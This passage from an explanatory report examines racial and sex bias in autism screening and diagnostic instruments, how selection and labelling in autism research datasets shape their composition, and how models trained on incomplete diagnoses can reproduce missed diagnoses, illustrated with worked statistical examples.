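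An earlier study by Harrison, with 95 Black children, flagged three items. Only one of them, unusual or repetitive use of phrases, was also flagged by Kalb, and the two studies found bias in opposite directions. The three items flagged in Philadelphia had not been flagged before, but the earlier studies had not tested them. If particular ADOS-2 items had a strong and consistent racial bias, the results of these studies should agree more than they do.

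*Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2)* (Williams, 2022), a commentary on Kalb's study, concludes that gaps in diagnosis must come mainly from factors such as access to care, referrals and parents' concerns. This is reasonable as far as the scores are concerned, but the commentary also rules out bias in the specialist evaluation as a whole, which the study can't support. The ADOS-2 is only one part of that evaluation, and the experiment with school psychologists suggests that a child's race can influence professional judgement.

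### The ADOS-2 by sex

Kalb and colleagues were most concerned about the item on hand mannerisms, such as flapping or finger-flicking. In four of the five versions, this item worked differently for girls and boys, with moderate effects. Examiners were generally less likely to record these movements in a girl than in a boy with the same overall level of autism. The ADOS-2 score includes only four items on repetitive behaviour, so a fault in one could affect some girls even though the average effect on the total was small.

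The Philadelphia researchers found the reverse. *The under-identification of autism in females*, their analysis of 813 children, reports that examiners recorded more hand mannerisms and unusual interests in girls than in boys with equal trait levels, but scored girls as less autistic on four social items. *Examining Race- and Sex-Based Biases in Autism Assessments of Youth 5-19 years*, a poster by Nguyen, Simard and colleagues from the same group at the University of Notre Dame, lists these items as asking for information, commenting on others' emotions, insight into social situations, and shared enjoyment. The effect on the total score was about 0.41 points.

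Age may explain part of the disagreement. In *Sex Bias in the ADOS*, Wyman, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed all versions of the test with data on 19,564 people, the largest sample so far. They flagged 11 items for sex bias after correcting for the number of statistical tests. In the version for older teenagers and adults, females tended to score lower than equally autistic males on social items and higher on repetitive behaviour. The pattern reversed in versions for younger children or those with less language. Camouflaging could produce the adult result if people get better at hiding social difficulties as they grow up. But Kalb's results on hand mannerisms were the opposite of the Philadelphia team's, although both used the same version of the test, and Wyman and colleagues flagged that item only in the adult version. At least one of the earlier results is probably specific to its clinic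 or sample.

When errors on social and repetitive items go in opposite directions, they partly cancel in the total score. But a diagnosis requires difficulty in all three areas of social communication, so extra points for repetitive behaviour can't make up for social difficulties that an examiner missed. Yu and colleagues also note that many new diagnostic devices rely on a small set of behaviours, which makes errors less likely to cancel.

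The results are more worrying among toddlers who joined studies before anyone suspected autism. In *Sex-Related Measurement Bias in Autism Spectrum Disorder Symptoms*, Burrows, Sung and colleagues (2025) extended their earlier work on siblings to 3,106 younger siblings of autistic children, assessed at 20 to 40 months. Girls got lower scores for unusual eye contact than boys with the same underlying social difficulties. Children's responses to attempts to direct their attention, and the quality of their social approaches, were less closely related to social difficulty in girls than in boys, and no item worked better for girls.

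Correcting for sex typically shifted children's estimated social difficulties by 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate amount. For repetitive behaviour the shift was only 0.07. These figures can't be compared directly with the point differences in the clinic studies, which are on a different scale. Even after correction, girls had milder social difficulties than boys on average.

### The M-CHAT in everyday practice

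Far more children take the M-CHAT, the screening questionnaire for toddlers, than ever reach an ADOS-2. Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues, in *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network* (2019), ran the study of routine screening in 25,999 Philadelphia toddlers, and found that the questionnaire's accuracy varied between groups. The Hospitalist (2019) gives these figures:

| Group | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
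|---|---:|---:|
| White | 98% | 24% |
| Black | 92% | 12% |
| Asian | 90% | 11% |
| Other or multiple races | 94% | 13% |
| Higher-income families | 97% | 20% |
| Lower-income families | 92% | 12% |

Among toddlers who were never diagnosed with autism, the M-CHAT flagged 8% of Black children and 2% of white children. Some of the flagged Black children may have been autistic but undiagnosed. For that to explain the whole gap, though, about 6% of Black toddlers would have to be autistic children whom the M-CHAT flagged and clinicians then missed. Only 2.2% of all children in the study were diagnosed, so most of the extra flags were probably false alarms for autism.

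Differences between groups in false alarms on the M-CHAT may come from how clinics use the test rather than how its questions are worded. The test includes a follow-up interview meant to weed out false alarms, but *Standard screen misses majority of toddlers with autism* (Schenkman, 2019) reports that nearly 60% of the toddlers who should have had the interview did not. If clinics serving poorer families skipped it more often, their patients would have had more false alarms even with an unbiased questionnaire. Many of the flagged children also needed help for some other reason, since 72% of those who screened positive had some kind of developmental problem.

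The 9% of children who missed screening were disproportionately from minority groups, poorer families and homes where English was not spoken, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Minority children who were screened were also more likely to get a false positive.

The M-CHAT's positive predictive value was 8% for girls and 20% for boys. A test that was equally accurate in both sexes would produce a similar gap because fewer girls have a diagnosis, so the gap alone is not evidence of bias. For example, if 2.2% of all children are diagnosed, with four boys for every girl, a test with 39% sensitivity and 95% specificity in both sexes would have a positive predictive value of about 22% for boys and 6% for girls.

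Later work also found little sign that the M-CHAT overlooks girls more than boys. Eldeeb, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *Sex Differences in Early Autism Screening*, studied the revised version in 28,088 toddlers. Sensitivity was similar in both sexes, and autistic girls and boys had similar final scores. But the researchers evaluated only children whom a questionnaire or a doctor had flagged, so they could have missed autistic girls whom neither had flagged. One of the researchers, Diana Robins, co-owns the company that licenses the M-CHAT.

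*Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* reports a sensitivity of 55.6% in girls and 64.0% in boys among Swedish children who had serious complications around birth. The study included so few autistic girls that the true figure for girls could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 74%.

### Separate norms for girls and boys

One possible remedy is to compare girls with other girls. The SRS already does this. Its second edition adjusts scores for the child's sex, as *Exome sequencing of 85 Williams–Beuren syndrome cases*, a genetic study that used the questionnaire, explains. The adjusted score is

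T = 50 + 10 × (raw score − average for the child's sex) / standard deviation for that sex.

Boys generally score higher than girls, so when T-scores are calculated separately for each sex, the same T-score corresponds to a higher raw score for boys. *Quantitative autistic traits ascertained in a national survey* covered 22,529 Japanese schoolchildren and found that boys had higher average scores at every age, by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. For example, if the average raw score is 35 for boys and 30 for girls, with a standard deviation of 20 in both, the gap is that size. A T-score of 65 then corresponds to 65 raw points for a boy but 60 for a girl, so a girl with 62 points is above this cutoff and a boy with the same answers is below it.

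Burrows and colleagues argue for taking such differences into account. With a single threshold, a girl must differ more from the average girl than a boy must from the average boy to qualify for a diagnosis. Consistent with this, the gap in traits between diagnosed and undiagnosed siblings was larger among girls. If people expect more social skill from girls, a difficulty that is ordinary in a boy may also cause a girl more trouble with her friends. A study of an Israeli questionnaire, *Sex differences in autism screening* (2024), also suggests that gender-specific tools could have benefits.

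In 2019, the psychologist Somer Bishop argued against sex-specific scoring rules because the difference Bishop's team had found between autistic girls and boys on the ADOS, the ADI-R and the SRS was "really tiny," according to The Transmitter (2019). But comparing only diagnosed children is circular, as Tsirgiotis and colleagues pointed out. Bishop later co-authored Burrows's 2025 study, which suggests that diagnostic measures and criteria may benefit from considering sex differences.

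A better objection to separate norms is that they depend on the assumption that the test is biased. A lower cutoff for girls partly corrects the error if the test misses their traits, but if girls score lower because they have fewer autistic traits, it labels girls with milder traits as autistic. The norms can't show which explanation is true. A lower M-CHAT cutoff would also produce more false positives among girls, for whom more than 90% of positive results are already wrong, and Eldeeb and colleagues found that the standard cutoffs worked best for both sexes.

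Separate norms for girls and boys can't fix a poor test item. They adjust the scale as a whole, but if the quality of social approaches is a weak sign of autism in girls, a different cutoff won't make that item more informative. Someone must also choose which norms to use for a child whose gender identity differs from the sex on the form.

Separate norms can also mislead researchers. A girl and a boy with the same T-score may have different raw scores, so equal T-scores don't show that their traits are equal. ACAMH's *Do sex differences affect ASD symptom severity scores?* describes how Aaron Kaat and colleagues analysed data from nearly 9,000 diagnosed children. Girls scored as less severe than boys for repetitive behaviour on the ADOS and ADI-R, but more severe on a parent questionnaire. Parents may notice things that examiners don't, or may judge daughters against other girls. If a questionnaire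 has separate norms, they also raise girls' scores.

### Bias that runs through every item

Tests for differential item functioning can miss a bias that affects every item equally, because they estimate a child's trait level from the same items they are checking. If examiners scored girls 0.2 points too low on each of the 14 ADOS-2 items, the girls' totals would be 2.8 points too low, but no single item would stand out. Researchers would match each girl with a boy who had the same total but milder autism, and find that the two scored alike on each item.

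If bias raises the difficulty of every item by c for girls, a girl's response to item k depends on her trait level θ minus the raised difficulty, b_k + c. Since θ − (b_k + c) equals (θ − c) − b_k, the scores are exactly what they would be if the items were fair and every girl's trait level were lower by c. More data can't distinguish biased items from lower trait levels.

An outside measure of the trait could, in principle, reveal bias that runs across all the social items. Such bias would produce the kind of mismatch Lai's study found between women's self-reports and examiners' scores. But self-reports have their own errors, and a second examiner may share the first one's assumptions. Yu and colleagues point out that ADOS examiners train until they agree on 80% of scores, and that a culturally similar group could reach this level by being biased in the same way.

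Diagnosis is not an independent check either. Burrows and colleagues note that several of their sites required a child to pass the ADOS threshold before receiving a diagnosis, and some research studies exclude girls who score below it. A test will look accurate if researchers judge it against diagnoses that were based partly on its scores.

The choice of children can also hide bias. Behaviorist Book Club's *Equivalence of symptom dimensions in females and males with autism* describes a study by Frazier of 2,643 autistic young people and concludes that any sex difference in scores on the SRS or ADOS is real. This conclusion doesn't follow, because everyone in the study already had a diagnosis. If doctors refer girls only when their eye contact is clearly unusual, the eye-contact item will seem to work as well for the girls who reach a clinic as it does for boys. Sex bias on that item was negligible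 or absent in the clinic and research samples, but it appeared among the siblings, whom researchers had recruited as babies. The siblings' parents already had an autistic child, however, and may have been unusually alert to the signs.

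## How children get into autism datasets

The tests that may be less accurate for some groups of children also affect which children enter research data. An autistic child enters a dataset only after a parent or teacher notices signs of autism, a doctor refers her and a specialist diagnoses her. Researchers then have to invite her family to join a study, and the family must agree. In many studies, an examiner also repeats a test such as the ADOS-2 to confirm the diagnosis. Finally, researchers discard incomplete or poor-quality data.

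### How small gaps multiply

Suppose a country has 10,000 autistic boys and 5,000 autistic girls, who pass each step at these invented rates:

| Step | Boys who pass | Girls who pass | Boys left | Girls left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Being autistic | | | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| An adult notices | 90% | 80% | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| A doctor refers | 80% | 70% | 7,200 | 2,800 |
| A specialist diagnoses | 90% | 80% | 6,480 | 2,240 |
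| The family joins a study | 20% | 20% | 1,296 | 448 |
| A research test confirms | 90% | 80% | 1,166 | 358 |
| The data pass quality checks | 80% | 80% | 933 | 287 |

The ratio of boys to girls rises from 2:1 to 3.25:1, although the pass rates never differ by more than ten percentage points. In general,

dataset ratio = true ratio × (b₁ / g₁) × (b₂ / g₂) × … × (bₙ / gₙ),

where b and g are the pass rates of boys and girls at each step. Recruitment removes more children than any other step in the example, but it doesn't change the ratio because it removes the same share of boys and girls.

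As in any study of diagnosed girls, the 287 who remain may be more like autistic boys than autistic girls in general are. Recruiting twice as many girls by the same route would improve the ratio but mostly add girls of the same kind.

### What each collection accepts as proof

Many studies that try to detect autism from brain scans use the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange, or ABIDE, which pools scans that laboratories had already made for their own research. The first release, in 2012, contained 539 autistic people and 573 non-autistic controls. *Enhancing studies of the connectome in autism* (Di Martino, O’Connor and colleagues, 2017) describes a second release with another 487 autistic people and 557 controls. To establish the autism diagnoses in the second release, the laboratories combined a clinician's judgement with the ADOS or the ADI-R for 368 people, used the instruments alone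 for 92, and relied on medical records for 27.

ABIDE contains few people with an intellectual disability. In the second release, 97% of participants had an IQ above 80, whereas about a third or more of autistic eight-year-olds with cognitive data in the CDC's count had an intellectual disability. Participants also had to lie in a scanner for a recording of five to eight minutes, which many autistic children can't manage. Researchers who use the scans then remove more people. *A probabilistic deep learning approach for choroid plexus segmentation* excluded 410 people, or 18.5%, for problems such as missing data and extreme movement. Such checks are necessary, but they probably remove the most restless children more often than others.

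The Simons Simplex Collection has some of the strictest entry rules. According to SFARI's *Simons Simplex Collection*, it holds genetic samples and assessments from 2,600 families, each with one autistic child. Twelve university clinics had completed the assessments by 2011. According to a genetic study, *Relative Burden of Large CNVs on a Range of Neurodevelopmental Phenotypes*, a child had to meet the criteria on both the ADOS and the ADI-R, and an expert had to agree that the child was autistic. The clinics turned away children with a nonverbal IQ of 35 or below, serious birth complications, or an autistic first cousin or closer relative.

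The genetic study used 350 children from the collection. Girls made up 24 of the 97 who had an intellectual disability (25%), but only 25 of the 253 who did not (10%). This could be because autistic girls of average intelligence drop out before reaching such a collection, or because boys and girls really do differ in how often they have each kind of autism.

Families in the Simons Simplex Collection were also well educated. About 61% of the mothers had at least a bachelor's degree, according to figures in *Repetitive and restricted behaviors and interests in autism spectrum disorder*. The SRS study of American children suggested that children of less educated mothers receive fewer diagnoses than their traits would predict, so a collection like this one may widen the existing gap.

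An older archive, the Autism Genetic Resource Exchange (AGRE), looked for families with more than one autistic member. Developers can search the ADOS and ADI-R scores in such archives for a few items that predict a diagnosis, but not every child has these scores. *Defining the Contribution of CNTNAP2 to Autism Susceptibility* combined AGRE with other family collections, and 68% of the autistic participants had ADI-R scores and 52% had ADOS scores. A model built from the selected items, like the ADOS itself, will look too accurate if the scores helped to determine the diagnoses.

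Anyone in the United States who reads English or Spanish can join SPARK, the largest autism study, online by reporting a professional diagnosis of autism. It had enrolled about 130,000 autistic people by 2023, according to *Effectiveness of multimodal participant recruitment in SPARK* (Daniels, Law and colleagues, 2023). Few people seem to join without a diagnosis, since researchers who checked the medical records of a sample confirmed the diagnosis in 98.8%. The records show that a clinician diagnosed autism, but not whether the diagnosis was correct.

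Daniels and colleagues also show how many people drop out between signing up and supplying full data. They followed 31,715 adults, mostly parents, who joined in 2018 and 2019. 88% completed the online registration, 46% also returned a saliva sample, and 38% did both and filled in a medical questionnaire. Black and Hispanic participants were less likely than others to complete all the steps. However, the researchers knew the race and ethnicity of only about a quarter of the participants, who had filled in another questionnaire and so were already more engaged than most.

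Missing data can also create an apparent racial gap. *Evaluating Two Common Strategies for Research Participant Recruitment Into Autism Studies* compares Texas families who answered a survey with families who did not. White families made up 65% of those who answered and 53% of those who didn't. But race was unknown for 11% of those who answered and 29% of those who didn't. Among families whose race was known, the white shares were 73% and 74%, so race made almost no difference to who answered.

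Researchers who use SPARK may narrow it further. *Integrating de novo and inherited variants in 42,607 autism cases* reports that 23% of SPARK's autistic participants were female. *Clinical autism subscales have common genetic liabilities* included only children aged three to 17 who could speak, had complete questionnaires and had European ancestry. Girls made up 19% of the 6,064 who remained. Age may explain some of this difference, since women are often diagnosed as adults. The ancestry filter removed most minority children, despite any effort SPARK had made to recruit them.

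Health records avoid the recruitment steps, because children enter them by seeing a doctor. The evidence of autism is usually a diagnosis code. These datasets can be very large. *Machine Learning Prediction of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Rajagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that an Israeli model used routine developmental checks on 1.2 million children. But children must still be noticed, referred and diagnosed to get an autism code, and the records don't distinguish a child who was never assessed for autism from one whom a specialist assessed and found not to be autistic.

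Home videos can be collected without a clinic visit or a scanner, but the datasets are often small. *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos* (Rasool and Washington, 2026) used 100 videos from the phone game GuessWhat, 50 of autistic children and 50 of typically developing children. The researchers selected high-quality videos, which make faces easier to analyse but may favour families with better phones and lighting, and children who stay in front of the camera.

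The larger collections compare as follows. The SPARK figures come from the 15,330 autistic participants whose data Rajagopalan and colleagues used to train a model. The health record figure comes from the sex ratio among diagnosed American children in 2022.

| Collection | Proof of autism | Female share of autistic people | Race and ethnicity |
|---|---|---:|---|
| ABIDE, first release | Usually the ADOS | 12% | Not a required field |
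| ABIDE, second release | ADOS or ADI-R, usually with a clinician's judgement | 15% | Not a required field |
| Simons Simplex Collection | ADOS, ADI-R and expert judgement | 14% | 75% white, 5% Black, 4% Asian, 3% Hispanic, 13% mixed |
| SPARK | The family's report of a diagnosis | 22% | 87% white, 10% Black, 5% Asian; 18% Hispanic |
| US health records | A diagnosis code | About 25% | Depends on the population served |

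SPARK participants could choose more than one race, and some of the "mixed" children in the Simons Simplex Collection probably have a Black parent, so the two collections can't be compared exactly. In AGRE and a related government collection, 75% of families called themselves white and 1.5% African-American. ABIDE required laboratories to report each person's diagnosis, age and sex, but not race, so researchers have little data for testing whether a brain-scan model is racially biased.

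### Confirming diagnoses with the ADOS

Collections that require a research test have fewer girls and women than those that accept an existing diagnosis. The test could be the cause, but the collections also differ in age, recruitment and purpose. In *Exclusion of females in autism research*, D'Mello, Frosch and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of the test by looking at people before and after it.

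The study used a register of volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who said they already had an autism diagnosis. An examiner had given each of them the ADOS or ADOS-2 to see whether they qualified for studies. The analysis covered 145 fluent speakers aged 16 or over, 95 of them male and 50 female. Half of the women and girls (25) scored below the cutoff, compared with 19% of the men and boys (18). Excluding those who scored below the cutoff raised the ratio of males to females from 1.9:1 to 3.1:1.

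A newer way of scoring the same test narrowed the gap between the sexes but did not close it. The original score counted only communication and social interaction, on which the females averaged 6.8 points and the males 9.1. The newer score also counts repetitive behaviour, on which the sexes scored about the same. When the researchers rescored the tests this way, 41% of the females and 18% of the males fell below the cutoff.

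It is harder to say whether these exclusions were mistakes. If the volunteers' diagnoses were right, the ADOS wrongly excluded half of a group of autistic women and girls. But some of the exclusions were correct if community clinicians had mistaken anxiety for autism more often in women. D'Mello and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because they did not establish who had made each diagnosis or when.

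Individual items that work differently by sex probably explain little of the difference. In the Philadelphia study of children and teenagers, such items lowered girls' totals by about 0.4 points, whereas the gap here is 2.3 points. The remaining possible explanations are camouflaging across the whole session, milder autism among the women who volunteered, and mistaken diagnoses.

The ADOS also can't account for the most extreme sex ratios. D'Mello and colleagues compared their volunteers with people aged 16 or over in other collections. They found 7.8 males for every female in the first ABIDE release and 7.3 in the second, against 1.7 in SPARK. Two self-report surveys had more women than men. At MIT, using the ADOS multiplied the ratio of males to females by about 1.6. The same increase would raise SPARK's ratio from 1.7 to about 2.8, still far below ABIDE's. Laboratories must therefore have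 recruited mostly males before any testing, and women may also be more willing than men to join online surveys.

The study included nobody under 16 or with little speech, so it is weaker evidence about children. It also can't show how many research groups apply the cutoff so rigidly. The ADOS's designers advise against using it as the only measure, and a team that lets an experienced clinician overrule the score might exclude fewer women.

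Researchers may drop all the females from a dataset that has few. *Atypical Integration of Sensory-to-Transmodal Functional Systems Mediates Symptom Severity in Autism* used scans from both ABIDE releases but left all females out of the first because it had so few. Other laboratories never scanned any females. At least four of the 20 sites in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which trained models on the first ABIDE release, contributed only males. D'Mello and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,400 brain studies of autism, of which 434 included only males and four included only females.

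### Who counts as not autistic

A model also learns from the children labelled "not autistic", whom researchers usually check less carefully. In the second ABIDE release, laboratories used interviews to establish that 353 controls had no autism diagnosis, and questionnaires or reports by parents or participants for another 193. An autistic girl could pass either check if nobody had suspected she was autistic.

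The risk is greater in health records, because every child without a diagnosis code can become a control. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 girls, 20 of them autistic, and clinicians have diagnosed ten of the 20. The other ten make up only about 1% of the controls, but they are half of the autistic girls in the dataset.

The number of autistic children labelled "not autistic" may be much larger in a group that clinicians rarely diagnose. If autism is equally common among South Asian and White British children in Bradford, a developer who used the health records there would mislabel at least about 580 autistic South Asian children and correctly label fewer than half that many.

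Controls from autistic people's families are another likely source of wrong labels. Rajagopalan and colleagues drew their non-autistic group from SPARK families, and about one in five younger siblings of an autistic child is autistic too. Their model uses 28 facts that parents can report, such as the age when a child first smiled or spoke in sentences. In a test on new SPARK participants, it flagged 305 of the 1,460 people without a diagnosis as autistic. Those 305 had more autistic traits on a questionnaire, and more often had other developmental diagnoses, than the people it did not flag. Some may be autistic, in which case the test counted correct answers as errors, but the result fits equally well with a model that flags other developmental problems as autism.

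Comparison groups of adult volunteers can also include undiagnosed autistic people. In a survey described in *Shining a Light on a Hidden Population*, 18% of the women and 11% of the men had no autism diagnosis but reported enough traits for the researchers to class them as probably autistic. These shares are far too high to reflect the general population. The researchers think people who suspected they were autistic were especially keen to take part, women more so than men. A laboratory advertising for controls in an autism study might attract the same kind of people.

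Researchers can reduce contamination by screening controls, but strict screening can also remove people with other conditions, such as ADHD. In the second ABIDE release, at least 98% of controls had no history of any major neurodevelopmental disorder. Among the autistic people assessed for other conditions, about 60% had at least one further psychiatric diagnosis, most often ADHD or anxiety. A model could therefore separate the two groups partly by detecting ADHD. The unaffected siblings in the Simons Simplex Collection are also unrepresentative, because the clinics excluded families in which a sibling showed signs of autism.

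Children who come to a clinic are rarely as easy to sort as those in a dataset of autistic and typically developing children. Suppose a model detects developmental difficulty of any kind, rather than autism specifically, and flags 80% of autistic children, 5% of typically developing children and 50% of children with other conditions. In a dataset of 100 autistic and 100 typically developing children, it flags 85, of whom 80 (94%) are autistic. In a clinic where 40 of 100 children are autistic and the other 60 have other conditions, the same model flags 62, of whom only 32 (52%) are autistic. A doctor needs the second comparison, between autistic children and children with other conditions.

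Controls may also differ from autistic participants in ways unrelated to autism. In the SPARK data that Rajagopalan and colleagues used for training, 22% of the autistic group and 51% of the control group were female. As a result, 30% of the girls and women in the dataset were labelled autistic, compared with 61% of the boys and men. A model could improve its score by treating females as less likely to be autistic.

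That shortcut seems to have helped this model very little. When comparing a random autistic person with a random control, the model gave the autistic person the higher score 89.5% of the time with the sex field and 88.5% without it. Guessing would give 50%. Deleting the field may be less effective with brain scans, voices or videos, because a model can often infer a person's sex from them.

Race is harder to check in the same data. At most 39% of the controls had any of the five listed races, so comparing false alarms between Black and white controls would mean leaving out most of the control group.

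### The scraped faces

One widely used dataset labels children autistic because their photographs came from websites about autism, whereas the collections described so far started from a diagnosis that someone had made or reported. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded those photographs and added a similar number from elsewhere on the internet, labelling the children in the second group not autistic. Piosenka put the collection of more than 2,900 faces on Kaggle, a Google site where people share data for machine learning.

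Nobody can check these labels, because nobody knows who the children are. A child on a charity's website might be autistic, a sibling of an autistic child or a model in a stock photograph, and some children in the non-autistic half might be autistic. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, pointed out in The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* that the families had probably not agreed to the use of the pictures in research. Piosenka answered a similar complaint on Kaggle by saying that all the images were already public.

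A model can still score well on such data. If the two halves come from different kinds of website, they may differ in lighting, image quality, background or the children's ages, and a model can use any one of these differences to tell them apart. Testing it on photographs held back from the same collection would not expose the problem, because those photographs differ in the same way.

The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. Kaggle had removed the original by May 2022 for breaking its rules, but Piosenka put the files on Google Drive, and other users posted what appear to be copies. Researchers were still publishing work based on the dataset in 2025, when *PLOS One* ran a paper on recognising emotions in autistic children. For Better Science's *burt this bloke wont kaggle* (2026) lists that paper among the later retractions.

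Two separate complaints led the publisher Springer Nature to the dataset. In one, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported a paper for odd phrases that suggested machine-written text. The publisher's investigators concluded that the dataset was unreliable and that its creator had collected the images without ethical approval or consent. They then searched Springer Nature's other publications for it. In November 2025 the company began retracting 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters, and planned to remove the full text of all but one.

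By March 2026 most of these retractions were complete, according to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes many computing journals, had attached warnings to 25 articles, and Elsevier, PLOS and Wiley had also acted. Several papers from other publishers were still available without a retraction.

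Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist at Oxford, called the dataset "absolute bonkers". She and Alvares say that doctors can't diagnose autism from a face. Alvares thinks it is reasonable to ask whether autistic children's faces differ slightly on average, because the face and the brain develop at about the same time before birth. Answering that question would take a large set of photographs made under controlled conditions, with the families' consent and a clinician's diagnosis for each autistic child. Even then, the autistic group would include only children whom clinicians had diagnosed.

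## How a model learns from missed diagnoses

Even when clinicians have carefully diagnosed every child labelled autistic, a dataset can still train a model to overlook other autistic children. The argument has four premises:

1. Clinicians diagnose a smaller share of the autistic children in one group than in another.
2. The dataset treats a diagnosis as the truth, so it labels undiagnosed children "not autistic".
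3. Developers fit the model to reproduce those labels.
4. The missed children differ from the diagnosed ones, or developers set the cutoff so that the model flags only about as many children as clinicians diagnosed.

If all four hold, the model will tend to miss the same children that clinicians miss. Without the fourth, a model could learn from incomplete diagnoses and still find children clinicians had overlooked.

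### Counting the undiagnosed as not autistic

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied this problem in medicine generally. Developers often train models on the results of medical tests and count patients who never had the test as healthy. For each patient,

label = truth × tested,

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An autistic child whom a specialist assesses gets the label 1 × 1 = 1. An autistic child whom nobody assesses gets 1 × 0 = 0, the same label as a child who isn't autistic. The formula assumes that the test is always right, but "tested" can also mean "tested, with a correct result". It then covers a girl who hides her traits during an assessment and leaves without a diagnosis.

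Chang and colleagues call a difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship. It may be harmless if one group needs the test less often. Undertesting, by contrast, is a lower rate of testing among patients with the same risk of disease. In records of about 418,000 admissions to a Boston hospital, doctors ordered several common tests, including blood counts and chest X-rays, less often for Black patients than for white patients. This is disparate censorship, but it doesn't prove undertesting, because one group may have needed the tests less often.

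*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) explains that labels alone can't distinguish a rare condition from one that often goes unlabelled. Evidence that autism is underdiagnosed in a group therefore has to come from outside the training data. The study of younger siblings provides some for girls, and the Bradford records provide some for South Asian children in England. Underdiagnosis is less clear among Black American children, who now have a higher recorded rate of autism than white children.

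The second premise matters most in health records because, as *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* points out, a patient without a diagnosis code may still have the disease. It matters less in studies where researchers examine every child.

### If clinicians miss children at random

A standard model trained on such labels estimates the chance that a child has the label, rather than the chance that the child is autistic, according to *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024). Suppose clinicians find 80% of autistic boys and 50% of autistic girls, and that luck alone determines which children they find within each sex. If the model knows each child's sex, then

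score = true probability of autism × share found.

The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) shows that when the labelled cases are a random sample of all cases, a model's score is the true probability multiplied by the share of cases that are labelled. If 80% of autistic boys and 50% of autistic girls are diagnosed, a boy and a girl who each have a true probability of 0.7 score 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so a cutoff of 0.5 flags only the boy.

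With this cutoff, a boy needs a true probability of autism of at least 0.625 to be flagged, while a girl needs a probability of 1. The model would flag almost no girls, so in this case it does worse than the labels it learned from, which reflect that clinicians had found half of the autistic girls.

The model would still rank girls correctly against each other, because it multiplies all their true probabilities by the same number. A girl with a true probability of 0.9 scores 0.45, above the girl who scores 0.35. A clinic with room to assess 20 girls could use the scores to choose the 20 most likely to be autistic. But the scores would mislead a clinic choosing between girls and boys, because a boy with a true probability of 0.6 scores 0.48, above the girl with a true probability of 0.9.

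Dividing each score by the share of autistic cases that clinicians found would correct the error. If they found half, a score of 0.35 would become 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7. But developers can't learn that share from the labels. They could also lower the cutoff, but recorded diagnosis rates are a poor guide to how far. Suppose 100 of 5,000 girls are autistic and clinicians have diagnosed 50 of them. If developers choose a cutoff that flags 1% of girls, to match the records, the model will flag 50 girls. Even if it ranks every autistic girl above every girl who isn't autistic, it will miss 50 of the 100 autistic girls.

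The errors do less harm if researchers can exclude missed children from the controls. Of every 100 girls with a true probability of 0.7, 70 are autistic, and clinicians find 35 of those. If the dataset includes all 100 girls, 35 have the autism label, which gives the score of 0.35. If researchers leave out the 35 missed girls, 35 of the remaining 65 have the label, and the score rises to 0.54. The same change raises the boy's score to 0.65. The model still underestimates the girl's probability more than the boy's, but a cutoff of 0.5 now flags both.

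### If the missed children are different

Clinicians rarely miss patients at random. *Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* notes that patients with severe symptoms are more likely to be diagnosed than those with mild ones. In autism, the missed children may also show different signs from diagnosed children, such as interests that look ordinary, or may be good at camouflaging their traits.

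Suppose, as in the earlier example of the quiet presentation, that clinicians find 80% of autistic children with obvious signs and 20% of those with subtle signs. Here are the resulting scores for three girls:

| Signs | True probability of autism | Share found | Model's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Obvious | 0.7 | 80% | 0.56 |
| Obvious | 0.3 | 80% | 0.24 |
| Subtle | 0.7 | 20% | 0.14 |

The girl with subtle signs now ranks below a girl who is less than half as likely to be autistic. Lowering the cutoff for all girls or dividing all their scores by the same number wouldn't correct this order. A boy with subtle signs would get the same low score. If clinicians never diagnosed children with subtle signs, the score would be zero, and statistical corrections couldn't help. Chang and Wiens (2024) propose one such correction in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, but acknowledge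 that it can't learn about patients who have no chance of being tested.

Chang and colleagues worked out when a model can still rank patients correctly despite undertesting. In their theory, it can if doctors miss only the milder cases, because the most severely affected patients are still the most likely to be labeled as having the disease. The ranking can fail if doctors look for the wrong signs. The researchers simulated this by changing which features indicated disease in one group while testing still depended on the usual features. The gap in how well the model ranked patients in the two groups grew as the signs differed more and as fewer patients were tested.

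In another simulation, two groups had the same signs but different levels of risk. Undertesting the high-risk group led to large gaps in accuracy. Undertesting the low-risk group had little effect, with a difference in ranking accuracy of at most 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second result would be reassuring for girls if autism is rarer in them but looks the same as in boys, and much less so if girls have different signs, which researchers still dispute. The simulations also assumed that the features could separate ill from healthy patients perfectly, which is unrealistic for autism.

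### Why a test against the labels can mislead

Developers usually test a model against the same kind of labels they used to train it. Suppose clinicians have diagnosed 100 of 200 autistic girls and 160 of 200 autistic boys. In each group, a model flags 90% of the diagnosed autistic children, 50% of the undiagnosed autistic children and nobody else. It therefore flags 90 diagnosed and 50 undiagnosed girls, and 144 diagnosed and 20 undiagnosed boys.

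| | Girls, against the labels | Girls, in truth | Boys, against the labels | Boys, in truth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% | 90% | 82% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

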